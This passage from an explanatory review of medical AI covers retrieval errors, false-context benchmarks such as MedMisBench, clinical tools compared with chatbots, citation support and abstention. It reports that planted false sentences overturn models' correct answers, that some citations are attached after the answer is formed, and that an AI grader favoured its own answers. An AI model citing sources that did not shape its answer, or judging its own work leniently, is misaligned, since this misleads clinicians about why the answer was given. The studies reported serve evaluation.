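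The repaired search still produced many errors. Experts checked a sample of the JAMA cases and found that 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant. Using a draft answer as the query can also reinforce an early error. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus, so the search found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child actually had. When clinicians reviewed 40 of the dermatology cases, they found that Llama-3.1-8B had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used the repaired search, the standard search or no search.

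### False, outdated and conflicting documents

So far the problem has been irrelevant text, but a relevant passage can also be wrong. The model has to let documents override its memory in order to use a new guideline, but then it will also follow documents that are false.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily false context misleads models. It adds a plausible but false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions. With these sentences added, average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Linzmayer and Elhadad took the questions for their study of misleading context from this benchmark.

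The sentence's effect depended on its apparent source and the type of claim it made. It overturned 69.5% of previously correct answers when it looked like part of a guideline or a discharge note, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and only 18.5% when it appeared as a patient's own claim. Invented exceptions to a rule overturned 64.1% of correct answers and altered thresholds 60.9%, while irrelevant but eye-catching details overturned 20.9%. This is a problem for retrieval, because a medical search mostly returns authoritative documents full of rules, thresholds and exceptions.

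Mahmud Omar and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026). According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the 20 models the team tested accepted false statements more often in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports acceptance rates of almost 47% for discharge notes and about 32% overall. These rates aren't comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because Omar's team measured whether a model accepted the false statement, not whether its answer to a medical question changed.

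MedMisBench probably overstates the danger in ordinary use. Every question in the main test came with a false sentence, whereas most documents in a curated medical library are presumably sound. Also, when clinicians and researchers reviewed a sample, they judged that the original answer was still correct despite the added sentence in 84.3% of cases, so a few of the models' changed answers may have been reasonable.

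The models in the main test also had no way to check the claim. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool on especially hard questions, the share of its correct answers that were overturned fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. With search, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% of its correct answers. Search can therefore protect against false text as well as introduce it, but the protection depends on how well the model weighs sources against each other. Warning models that the added context might be false helped less, reducing the share overturned by 10 to 14 percentage points.

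Zhou and colleagues also tested conflicting evidence by giving the models a true sentence in favour of the right answer together with a false one for each wrong answer. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. However, 18.7% of the previously correct answers became wrong, while some wrong answers became correct. The stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their correct answers, but the worst of the open-weight and medical models lost 52%.

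That is fairly encouraging, since a search normally returns several passages. But the test guaranteed that one of the sentences was true and relevant, whereas in the system that Kim and colleagues built, nearly a third of questions had no relevant passage.

Real conflicts between documents are often less clear-cut. For example, the Irish and American warnings about nitrofurantoin differ for a patient who is 37 weeks pregnant, but neither document is false, and a good answer would report the disagreement. MedMisBench can't test whether a model does this because each of its questions has one right answer. It also doesn't test outdated guidance separately. The altered thresholds come closest, since a cut-off from an old guideline can look just as official as the current one. A system that stores the date of each document could filter out some old guidance, but only if the index also contains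 the newer version.

### Clinical tools against general chatbots

Products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are more elaborate than the system Kim and colleagues built. Three studies have compared such tools to general models, with conflicting results.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that three general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The test used 500 exam questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against criteria agreed by physicians. *Nature Medicine* published an updated version of the paper in June 2026. It covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

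The general models again outperformed the clinical tools. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini had the highest exam score, 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools just over 60%. The published version of the study also includes 100 questions based on real physician queries. Spichak reports that the team added them after peer reviewers warned that general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system produced it, and they also favoured the general models.

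*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse shortly afterwards. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's lead was largest for the quality of its sources, at +39.

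The third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), measured potential harm to patients. Its July 2026 version covers 20 general and medical models and four widely used clinical retrieval tools. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues, published version | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) |
|---|---|---|---|
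| Questions | 500 exam questions, 500 HealthBench prompts, 100 based on physicians' queries | 620 OpenEvidence queries, 187 HealthBench questions | 100 specialist consultations, each with ten variants |
| Graders | Three AI models for the benchmarks, 12 physicians for the queries | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty | An AI grader applying the ratings of 29 physicians |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 models, including GPT-5.5 |
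| Interests | Senior author consults for Google | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians | Three lead authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind |
| Better result | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical retrieval tools |

Both companies criticized the *Nature Medicine* study. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence complained of "irredeemable methodological flaws", including benchmark questions that the general models had probably seen before, and asked the journal to retract it. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce the study, and that it had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The researchers had released their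 grading criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set of physicians' queries.

Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. He declined to comment further. The 2025 preprint lists his consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini, and his shares in three other companies.

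Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons why the two studies disagree. Their questions came from OpenEvidence, while the physicians' queries in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, and doctors may use the two tools for different purposes. Feng and colleagues also had many more graders, from 36 states rather than one institution, who compared answers side by side instead of scoring each one alone.

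The source of the questions can't fully explain the conflict, though, because both studies used HealthBench and still disagreed. Physicians in the Feng study preferred OpenEvidence on those questions too, by 14 points on accuracy, whereas the AI graders in the *Nature Medicine* study put it far behind. The use of AI graders may be part of the reason. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the same pairs of answers as the physicians, it strongly favoured its own answers.

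The age of the answers may also matter. Vishwanath and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's answers for the preprint in September 2025 and UpToDate's that November. Neither tool's exam scores changed between the preprint and the published version, which suggests that the team reused the old answers and compared them with general models from 2026. Feng and colleagues used the version of OpenEvidence available in June 2026.

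How researchers submit questions to a product can also affect its score. The preprint describes typing questions into the clinical tools through a web browser, while Feng and colleagues connected to OpenEvidence through software. The NOHARM team tried both methods on part of its benchmark, and in every comparison it could make, products scored lower when the questions were entered by hand. The tests took place on different dates, so the comparison may not be fair, but doctors normally use the web version.

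The Feng study has the better design in several respects. Its graders were specialists in the topic of each question, the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, and anyone can inspect the questions and answers. OpenEvidence ran its survey itself and has presumably tuned its product for the kind of question its users ask. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the task, and about half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders favoured it more strongly, but physicians without accounts also preferred it, by 23 points on accuracy. The median time per comparison was about two minutes, which is enough to form a preference but hardly enough to check two long answers against the literature.

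### Severe errors in specialist consultations

NOHARM shows more clearly how the errors could affect patients. Its 100 cases come from written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm they would do. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the most serious rating. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate.

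Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases included advice that could cause severe harm. Wu and colleagues compared this with a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system was better than inaction, but its rate was only about a third lower. This comparison is more relevant to patients who face a long wait for a specialist than to those who can see one soon.

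More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An omission, such as a missing test, is harder for a doctor to catch than a bad drug recommendation, because the answer contains nothing to object to. Some of these omissions may be less serious than they sound. The AI grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions across all severity grades concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as rates of real harm.

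The four clinical retrieval tools showed no statistically significant differences, so the study supports them as a group without showing which is best. The researchers asked several companies for permission and tested only tools they could access through software. The lead authors' ties to Google don't explain the result, since those ties would more likely favour the general models.

NOHARM doesn't show that retrieval made the clinical tools safer, because they also differ from general models in other ways, such as the standing instructions their developers write. Telling the general models to give complete advice raised their scores. The same instruction lowered the clinical tools' scores, probably because they already had carefully written instructions. The clinical tools stayed ahead as a group under every prompt, so such instructions may not account for the whole difference. To find out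 how much retrieval contributes, researchers would need to run the same product with retrieval switched off, as Kim and colleagues did with the system they built.

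## Do the cited sources support what the answer says?

Cited sources often don't support what the answer says. When GPT-4o searched the web before answering medical questions, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its statements. The figure was over 40% for Google's AI summaries, tested in September 2026. OpenEvidence's references are nearly always real, but there seems to be no large published test of whether they support its answers.

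### Four questions about one citation

A clinician who sees the NICE link in the nitrofurantoin example might ask whether the source exists, whether it is relevant to the question, whether it supports the statement it is attached to, and whether the model used it to form that statement. They can look the source up in a database to check that it exists, but they have to read it to judge whether it is relevant and supports the statement. Only experiments can show whether the model used it.

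A real source may have nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which models had to cite a PubMed ID, the number that identifies an article in that database, for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different IDs. Only 15.3% led to clinically relevant papers, and 78.9% led to papers in unrelated fields. A clinician who checked only that the article existed would be falsely reassured. Searching for documents before answering doesn't remove the problem, since more than half of the passages cited in the tests by Kim and colleagues were irrelevant.

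A relevant source may also fail to support the claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a model that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy.

### Measuring support

Statement-level support is the share of all statements that the cited sources back. Response-level support is the share of answers in which those sources back every statement. Suppose a model gives ten answers of five statements each, and five of the answers each contain one unsupported statement. Statement-level support is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but response-level support is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

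The share of answers that are fully supported also depends on their length. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, 77% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but only 36% of twenty-statement answers would be. A system can therefore raise this share by writing shorter answers, which in medicine may mean leaving out a warning.

In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) measure citation recall, the share of statements that their attached sources together fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support their statement. A system that attached twenty articles to every sentence might do well on recall but badly on precision, and its readers would have many useless links to open.

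Partial support is common in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which the evidence only partly supported 62.4% of claims. For example, if a model writes that nitrofurantoin is effective and safe throughout pregnancy, a source may support the claim about effectiveness but contradict the one about safety. Whether a study counts such a sentence as supported can change its results considerably.

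### The 2025 baseline

The best-known test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) published in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They applied it to seven models, using 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and sources sometimes contradicted the statements. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

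The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), explains the method using an earlier set of 1,200 questions and five models:

1. GPT-4 reads a web page and writes a question that the page can answer. The pages come from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
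2. The model under test answers in two or three sentences and gives web addresses for its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate medical facts. A sentence giving the rate of a disease in men and in women becomes two statements.
4. The software downloads the text of each source.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. Three statements and two sources make six pairs, and a statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it.

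The last step is lenient because it gives credit even when the supporting source is attached to a different sentence. The SourceCheckup team chose this rule because some models put links after each statement and others list them at the end.

Three doctors checked GPT-4's verdicts on 284 pairs. The verdicts matched the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a majority view is steadier than a single opinion. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. A smaller test on Claude's answers showed no sign that GPT-4 judged its own more leniently. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs from GPT-4 with web search that the software had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were.

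The preprint results show how much search helped, at least with the models of early 2024.

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Responses fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

GPT-4 with web search averaged about six statements per answer, and 54% of its answers were fully supported. Only about one in ten would have been if the unsupported statements had been spread randomly across answers. They were concentrated in certain answers, partly because the model gave no sources in more than 20% of its responses. These responses make up nearly half of those that were not fully supported. They still count as failures, but readers can see that the sources are missing.

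Support also varied with the type of question. The sources cited by GPT-4 with web search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. The Reddit questions were often open-ended, with no single page that answered them. They are also the closest of the three types to what a worried patient might type into a chatbot.

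### Newer models and products

Products that search a fixed medical library have largely solved the problem of invented references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers, an average of 33 per answer. They confirmed no fabrications, and most of the references were recent and from high-impact journals. They did not test whether the references supported the claims.

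A much smaller comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, found the same. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but only five of the 33 from ChatGPT-4o. Most of ChatGPT's other references were vague mentions of guidelines, and five were fabricated.

There is little evidence on whether OpenEvidence's sources support its answers. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog, describes a study by Paije Wilson and four colleagues in a clinical pharmacy journal. They asked OpenEvidence drug-therapy questions and found that it summarised some of its sources inaccurately, but the post doesn't include the error rate.

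The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues strongly preferred OpenEvidence for the quality of its sources, but their preference doesn't show whether those sources support the answers either. In the main analysis, they saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. Their agreement on which answers were easier to verify was also only 9%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, compared with 23% to 38% for the other qualities they rated.

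General models still do badly when they cite without searching. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven instructions on how to format citations. They then tried to match each citation to a PubMed article and used their own small model, also called Med-V1, to judge whether the article supported the claim.

The citation format made a large difference. When the models used styles common in medical journals, 61% to 83% of citations matched a real article. Only 45% to 50% did in the APA and MLA styles, which are more common in the social sciences and humanities. Some of this gap may come from the matching software, which could miss a real article if its title was garbled. When the models gave only PubMed IDs, every ID matched an article, presumably because nearly any number of the right length belongs to one. But the article did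 not support the claim in 86% of cases for GPT-5 and 96% for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5 cited an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers.

GPT-5 was no more reliable than GPT-4o in the five ordinary citation styles. When a citation matched an article, 45% to 53% of GPT-5's claims lacked support, compared with 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 made far more claims per answer (19 to 36, compared with 5 to 7), so it produced more of both supported and unsupported claims. A rough calculation from the two sets of rates suggests that even in the medical styles, only 30% to 50% of citations led to a real article that supported the claim.

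*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a study based on orthopaedic guidelines, found that 49.34% of references had every bibliographic detail correct. References with minor typing errors counted as failures, and the figure doesn't measure whether the sources support what the answers say.

The most recent large test covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The classifier HallOumi then compared 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them and rated 47.1% as supported. HallOumi rated fewer statements as supported than people did, so the researchers estimated a corrected rate of 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent whose child had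 bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

Another 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Overviews that cited nothing at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though the pattern was weaker for short questions. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental health questions, found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's responses, 7.1% of Google's overviews and 0.3% of Perplexity's responses.

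The next table compares these results with those from *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* (MedAESQA), in which experts judged the references in 1,200 machine-written answers.

| Study | System | What the study counted | Share supported | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup | GPT-4o with web search | All statements, against any source in the answer | About 70% | Language model |
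| MedAESQA | Various systems | References, against the statement they were attached to | 68% | Human experts |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-5, ordinary citation styles | Claims whose reference matched a real article | 47% to 55% | Med-V1 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | Statements with readable citations | 47%, or 57% corrected | HallOumi |

These rates don't form a trend, because the studies used different questions and counted different things. But in none of the studies were citations nearly reliable enough for a reader to assume that a link supports the sentence next to it. Bad citations don't necessarily mean bad answers. The MedAESQA experts found 92% of the answers acceptable, though about a third of the references didn't support the statements.

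### How far to trust automatic checkers

Most of these figures come from verifiers, which are models that check whether a source supports a statement. People can't check 58,000 pairs by hand. Developers can also build a verifier into a product to check each claim in an answer before the user sees it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explores this approach. Large models are expensive for this work, so Jin and colleagues trained Med-V1, a cheaper model with three billion parameters. It scores each pair from −2 (the article clearly refutes the claim) to +2 (the article strongly supports it).

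On 14,274 claim-source pairs from five collections, Med-V1 matched the labels about 73% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-4o and GPT-5. Many of the labels were doubtful, so a mismatch was not always an error. Two reviewers examined 200 of the mismatches and decided that in 139 of them Med-V1's verdict was acceptable or the claim was too poorly worded to judge. In one case, the claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only two. The label was neutral, and Med-V1 had chosen partial support. However, the reviewers could see Med-V1's written reasoning, and a fluent explanation may have made its verdicts look better than they were.

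Experts also disagree about whether a source supports a statement. Three people with biomedical training each labelled 100 of the pairs that Jin and colleagues had created for training, then agreed on joint answers after discussing their differences. Even when the only choices were support, contradiction or neither, their first judgements matched the joint answers for 73 to 78 of the 100 pairs. A verifier can't score much higher than this against any one expert's labels, and a difference of a few points between two products may reflect only who did the labelling.

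The choice of verifier and questions can have a much larger effect. Agnoli and colleagues compare their result with two earlier tests of Google's overviews on questions outside medicine. One used the same HallOumi classifier and found 33% of statements unsupported. The other used simpler questions and a general language model as the judge, and found 11%. The uncorrected figure for health questions was 53%. It's hard to say how much of the variation is due to the difficulty of medicine.

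Some errors occur because the verifier can't read the whole source. Med-V1 receives only an article's title and abstract, so it may label a claim unsupported when the evidence is in a table in the body of the paper. HallOumi had the text of the cited web pages, but some sites block automated access. Agnoli and colleagues excluded 2,618 statements because at least one cited page was unavailable and the others gave no support.

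A verifier also checks one source at a time, normally without assessing the study's quality or looking for better studies that found the opposite. A statement about a drug could therefore be rated fully supported because it cites one small, favourable trial. According to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), the 2025 round of TREC BioGen, a public competition for biomedical question-answering systems, tried to address this by requiring systems to find articles that contradict a claim as well as ones that support it.

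### Human authors miscite too

Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on 6,152 clinical guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single article. Med-V1 classified the cited article as at least partly contradicting the statement in about 2,700 cases, or 5%.

Two people reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32 as misattributions. The other 68 included errors by Med-V1, badly extracted claims, and cases that the abstract alone couldn't settle. Seventeen of the 32 concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

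If the sample is typical, about 1.5% of the guideline citations contradict the statements they are attached to. The true rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the citations that Med-V1 had passed or marked as neutral. The 1.5% isn't comparable with the 30% or more for AI systems, which counts statements the source merely fails to support as well as those it contradicts.

These errors matter for retrieval because medical systems search guidelines, among other documents. A model could quote and cite the knee-surgery guideline accurately, and a verifier would pass the answer. Someone would find the mistake only by checking the trial that the guideline cites.

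### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass all the tests above even if the source did not influence the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees.

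Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for sources to attach to each sentence. Others retrieve documents, write an answer, and then run a separate search for citations, so the citations may link to documents that were never in the model's input. A model can also add citations while writing from the retrieved documents, but these are not guaranteed to be faithful.

Wallat and colleagues tested a model of this last kind, Cohere's Command R+, on general-knowledge questions answered from Wikipedia. The model receives five passages with each question, and its standard instructions tell it to write an answer without citations, then a version with them. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.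 A model that cites passages for their evidence should ignore a phrase added without any supporting facts.

When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was on a relevant topic but previously uncited, 55% if the model had cited it for something else, and 12% if it was random. The model therefore seems to choose its citations partly by matching words.

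The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, and the test doesn't show how many of the model's normal citations were made up after the fact. A relevant passage with the right answer added at the end may also look like weak support. The test used only one model, from 2024, and questions such as which penguin is the biggest.

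*MedCite* gives a medical example of citations that support an answer without having influenced it. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o no documents and had it answer yes-or-no biomedical questions with an explanation. A search engine then attached the three closest PubMed articles to each statement, too late to affect the answer. Together, the articles fully supported about 80% of the statements. With the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the figure was 61%.

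The Google results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate it was. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with them. The overviews may come mostly from the model's memory, with sources found to match. But the cited pages may also be out of date or incomplete, in which case following them closely wouldn't make an overview more accurate.

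Citations therefore can't fix the problem that a model's stated reasons may differ from what led to its answer. If a colleague's remark leads a model to favour nitrofurantoin and the system then searches for a source, it will find the NICE entry, and the answer will look as though it came from NICE. If the remark had favoured another antibiotic, the search might well have found a source supporting that one.

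The link to NICE is still useful because it lets the clinician check the recommendation without relying on the model. Doctors similarly look up a dose they remember before prescribing it. The reference can show that the dose is wrong, even though the dose came from memory.

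## Can a medical model tell when it should not answer?

Medical models can only sometimes tell when they should not answer, and most answer too readily. In one study, reviewers judged that a clinician would have declined to answer 38 exam questions that had a fact missing, but the models abstained on only five. A model should answer only if its probability of being right is high enough, but that probability is hard to estimate because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

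### Reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. Missing facts are one of four main reasons for a medical model to abstain, and each reason calls for a different reply.

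| Reason to abstain | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing patient facts | A clinician asks for an antibiotic in pregnancy but gives no week. | Ask for the week. |
| No settled evidence | A clinician asks whether nitrofurantoin is acceptable at 37 weeks, where Irish and American warnings differ. | Report the disagreement and leave the decision to the clinician. |
| False premise | A patient asks which antibiotic will cure a cold, which is a viral infection. | Correct the premise. |
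| The model's own ignorance | A nurse asks what the hospital's own protocol recommends. | Admit the gap and refer the nurse to someone who has the protocol. |

Kirichenko and colleagues sort questions into six groups. They treat outdated knowledge as a separate problem and add questions of personal opinion and questions where the user's intention is unclear.

A plain refusal prevents a bad answer but doesn't help the user. Asking the user a question is better if they have the missing fact, as the clinician in the antibiotic example does, but it can't help when nobody knows the answer. Deferring to a person makes sense when that person knows more than the model or can examine the patient, provided someone is free to take the case. Developers also train models to refuse certain topics as a matter of policy, so a refusal doesn't always mean the model was uncertain.

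### Signs of doubt

The easiest signal to obtain is stated confidence, the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. This works with any product, but the percentage is generated text, just like the explanation, and nothing forces it to match the model's real success rate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks. They also cite one in which larger models produced better-calibrated estimates when the researchers used the right prompt.

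A model computes a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Free text is harder because an answer's probability depends on its wording as well as its content. "Nitrofurantoin" and "a week of nitrofurantoin" might be the same advice, but the model divides the probability between them. Providers may also withhold token probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) excluded OpenAI's reasoning models from part of the study because OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for them.

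A hospital can measure agreement without any access to the model's internals. It asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Differences in wording are a problem here too, and semantic entropy is a way round them. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the system then calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

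H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model answers the antibiotic question ten times. If all ten answers recommend nitrofurantoin, regardless of wording, the entropy is 0. If eight recommend nitrofurantoin and two cefalexin, it is 0.50, and if the answers split four, three and three among three drugs, it is 1.09. A developer could set the system to abstain when the entropy exceeds a chosen value. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

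### How sure is sure enough?

The threshold for answering depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + c) > c, so the model should answer only if:

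p > c/(1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The threshold rises to 80% if the penalty is four times the reward, and to 90% if it is nine times. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Most medical benchmarks have scored models this way, counting right answers and treating a wrong answer the same as no answer.

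Bad advice about a drug taken at the end of pregnancy is more serious than bad advice about a cough sweet, so no single threshold for declining to answer suits every question a product receives.

Abstaining can also harm patients, because they may go untreated, and doing nothing could cause severe harm in many of the NOHARM cases. If abstaining loses a points, the threshold for answering falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c at 9 and a at 2, it drops from 90% to 70%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then loses 1 point on average, while abstaining loses 2.

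The calculation is reliable only if the estimate of p is accurate. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. If c is 9 and there is no penalty for abstaining, a model following the rule will answer these questions and lose an average of 2 points on each.

Developers can choose a confidence threshold by testing several on questions with known answers. For each one, they calculate coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). If the confidence signal is useful, a stricter threshold lowers selective risk as well as coverage. If the signal carries no information, a stricter threshold discards right and wrong answers at about the same rate, so selective risk stays roughly the same.

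### A worked example of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers. It works in three steps:

1. The developers collect questions with known answers. For each question, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
2. They find the threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed.
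3. For a new question, the system calculates the same score for every option and keeps the options at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model gives these probabilities for the antibiotic question:

| Option | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | 0.62 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Cefalexin | 0.28 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Amoxicillin | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
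| Trimethoprim | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

The system would have answered if the set held one option, but it holds two, so the system defers the case to a clinician. It can also show the clinician both options, which is more helpful than only refusing to answer.

The method guarantees that at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer. The guarantee is an average over cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones the developers used to set the threshold. A threshold based on exam questions may therefore fail on messages from patients.

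The guarantee doesn't hold for each patient or each type of patient. Suppose 5% of cases involve pregnancy, and only half of the sets for those cases contain the right answer. The overall figure still reaches 90% if just over 92% of the other sets contain the right answer.

A system whose prediction sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time can still get more than 10% of the questions it answers wrong. Suppose it answers only when a set holds a single option. If 600 of 1,000 sets hold a single option, and all 100 sets that miss the correct answer are among them, the system answers 600 questions and gets one in six wrong. Developers therefore need to measure selective risk, the error rate on the questions the system answers, separately from coverage.

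### Offering the model a way out

Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction in MedAbstain, a test based on 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question appears in four versions: the original, the original with an extra option to abstain, a version with one key fact removed, and a version with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini chose the fact whose removal would most hinder a correct answer.

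The researchers tested mostly small open-weight models, along with four from OpenAI. The table gives the AMBOSS results for two of the models when prompted without worked examples or a request for reasoning.

| Version | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: average options in set | GPT-4.1: abstained | Qwen2.5-14B: correct | Qwen2.5-14B: average options in set | Qwen2.5-14B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
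| Original | 76% | 2.4 | Not offered | 54% | 3.7 | Not offered |
| Option to abstain | 74% | 2.7 | 0% | 48% | 5.1 | 14% |
| Key fact removed | 60% | 3.3 | Not offered | 43% | 4.5 | Not offered |
| Both changes | 60% | 4.1 | 0% | 37% | 5.8 | 21% |

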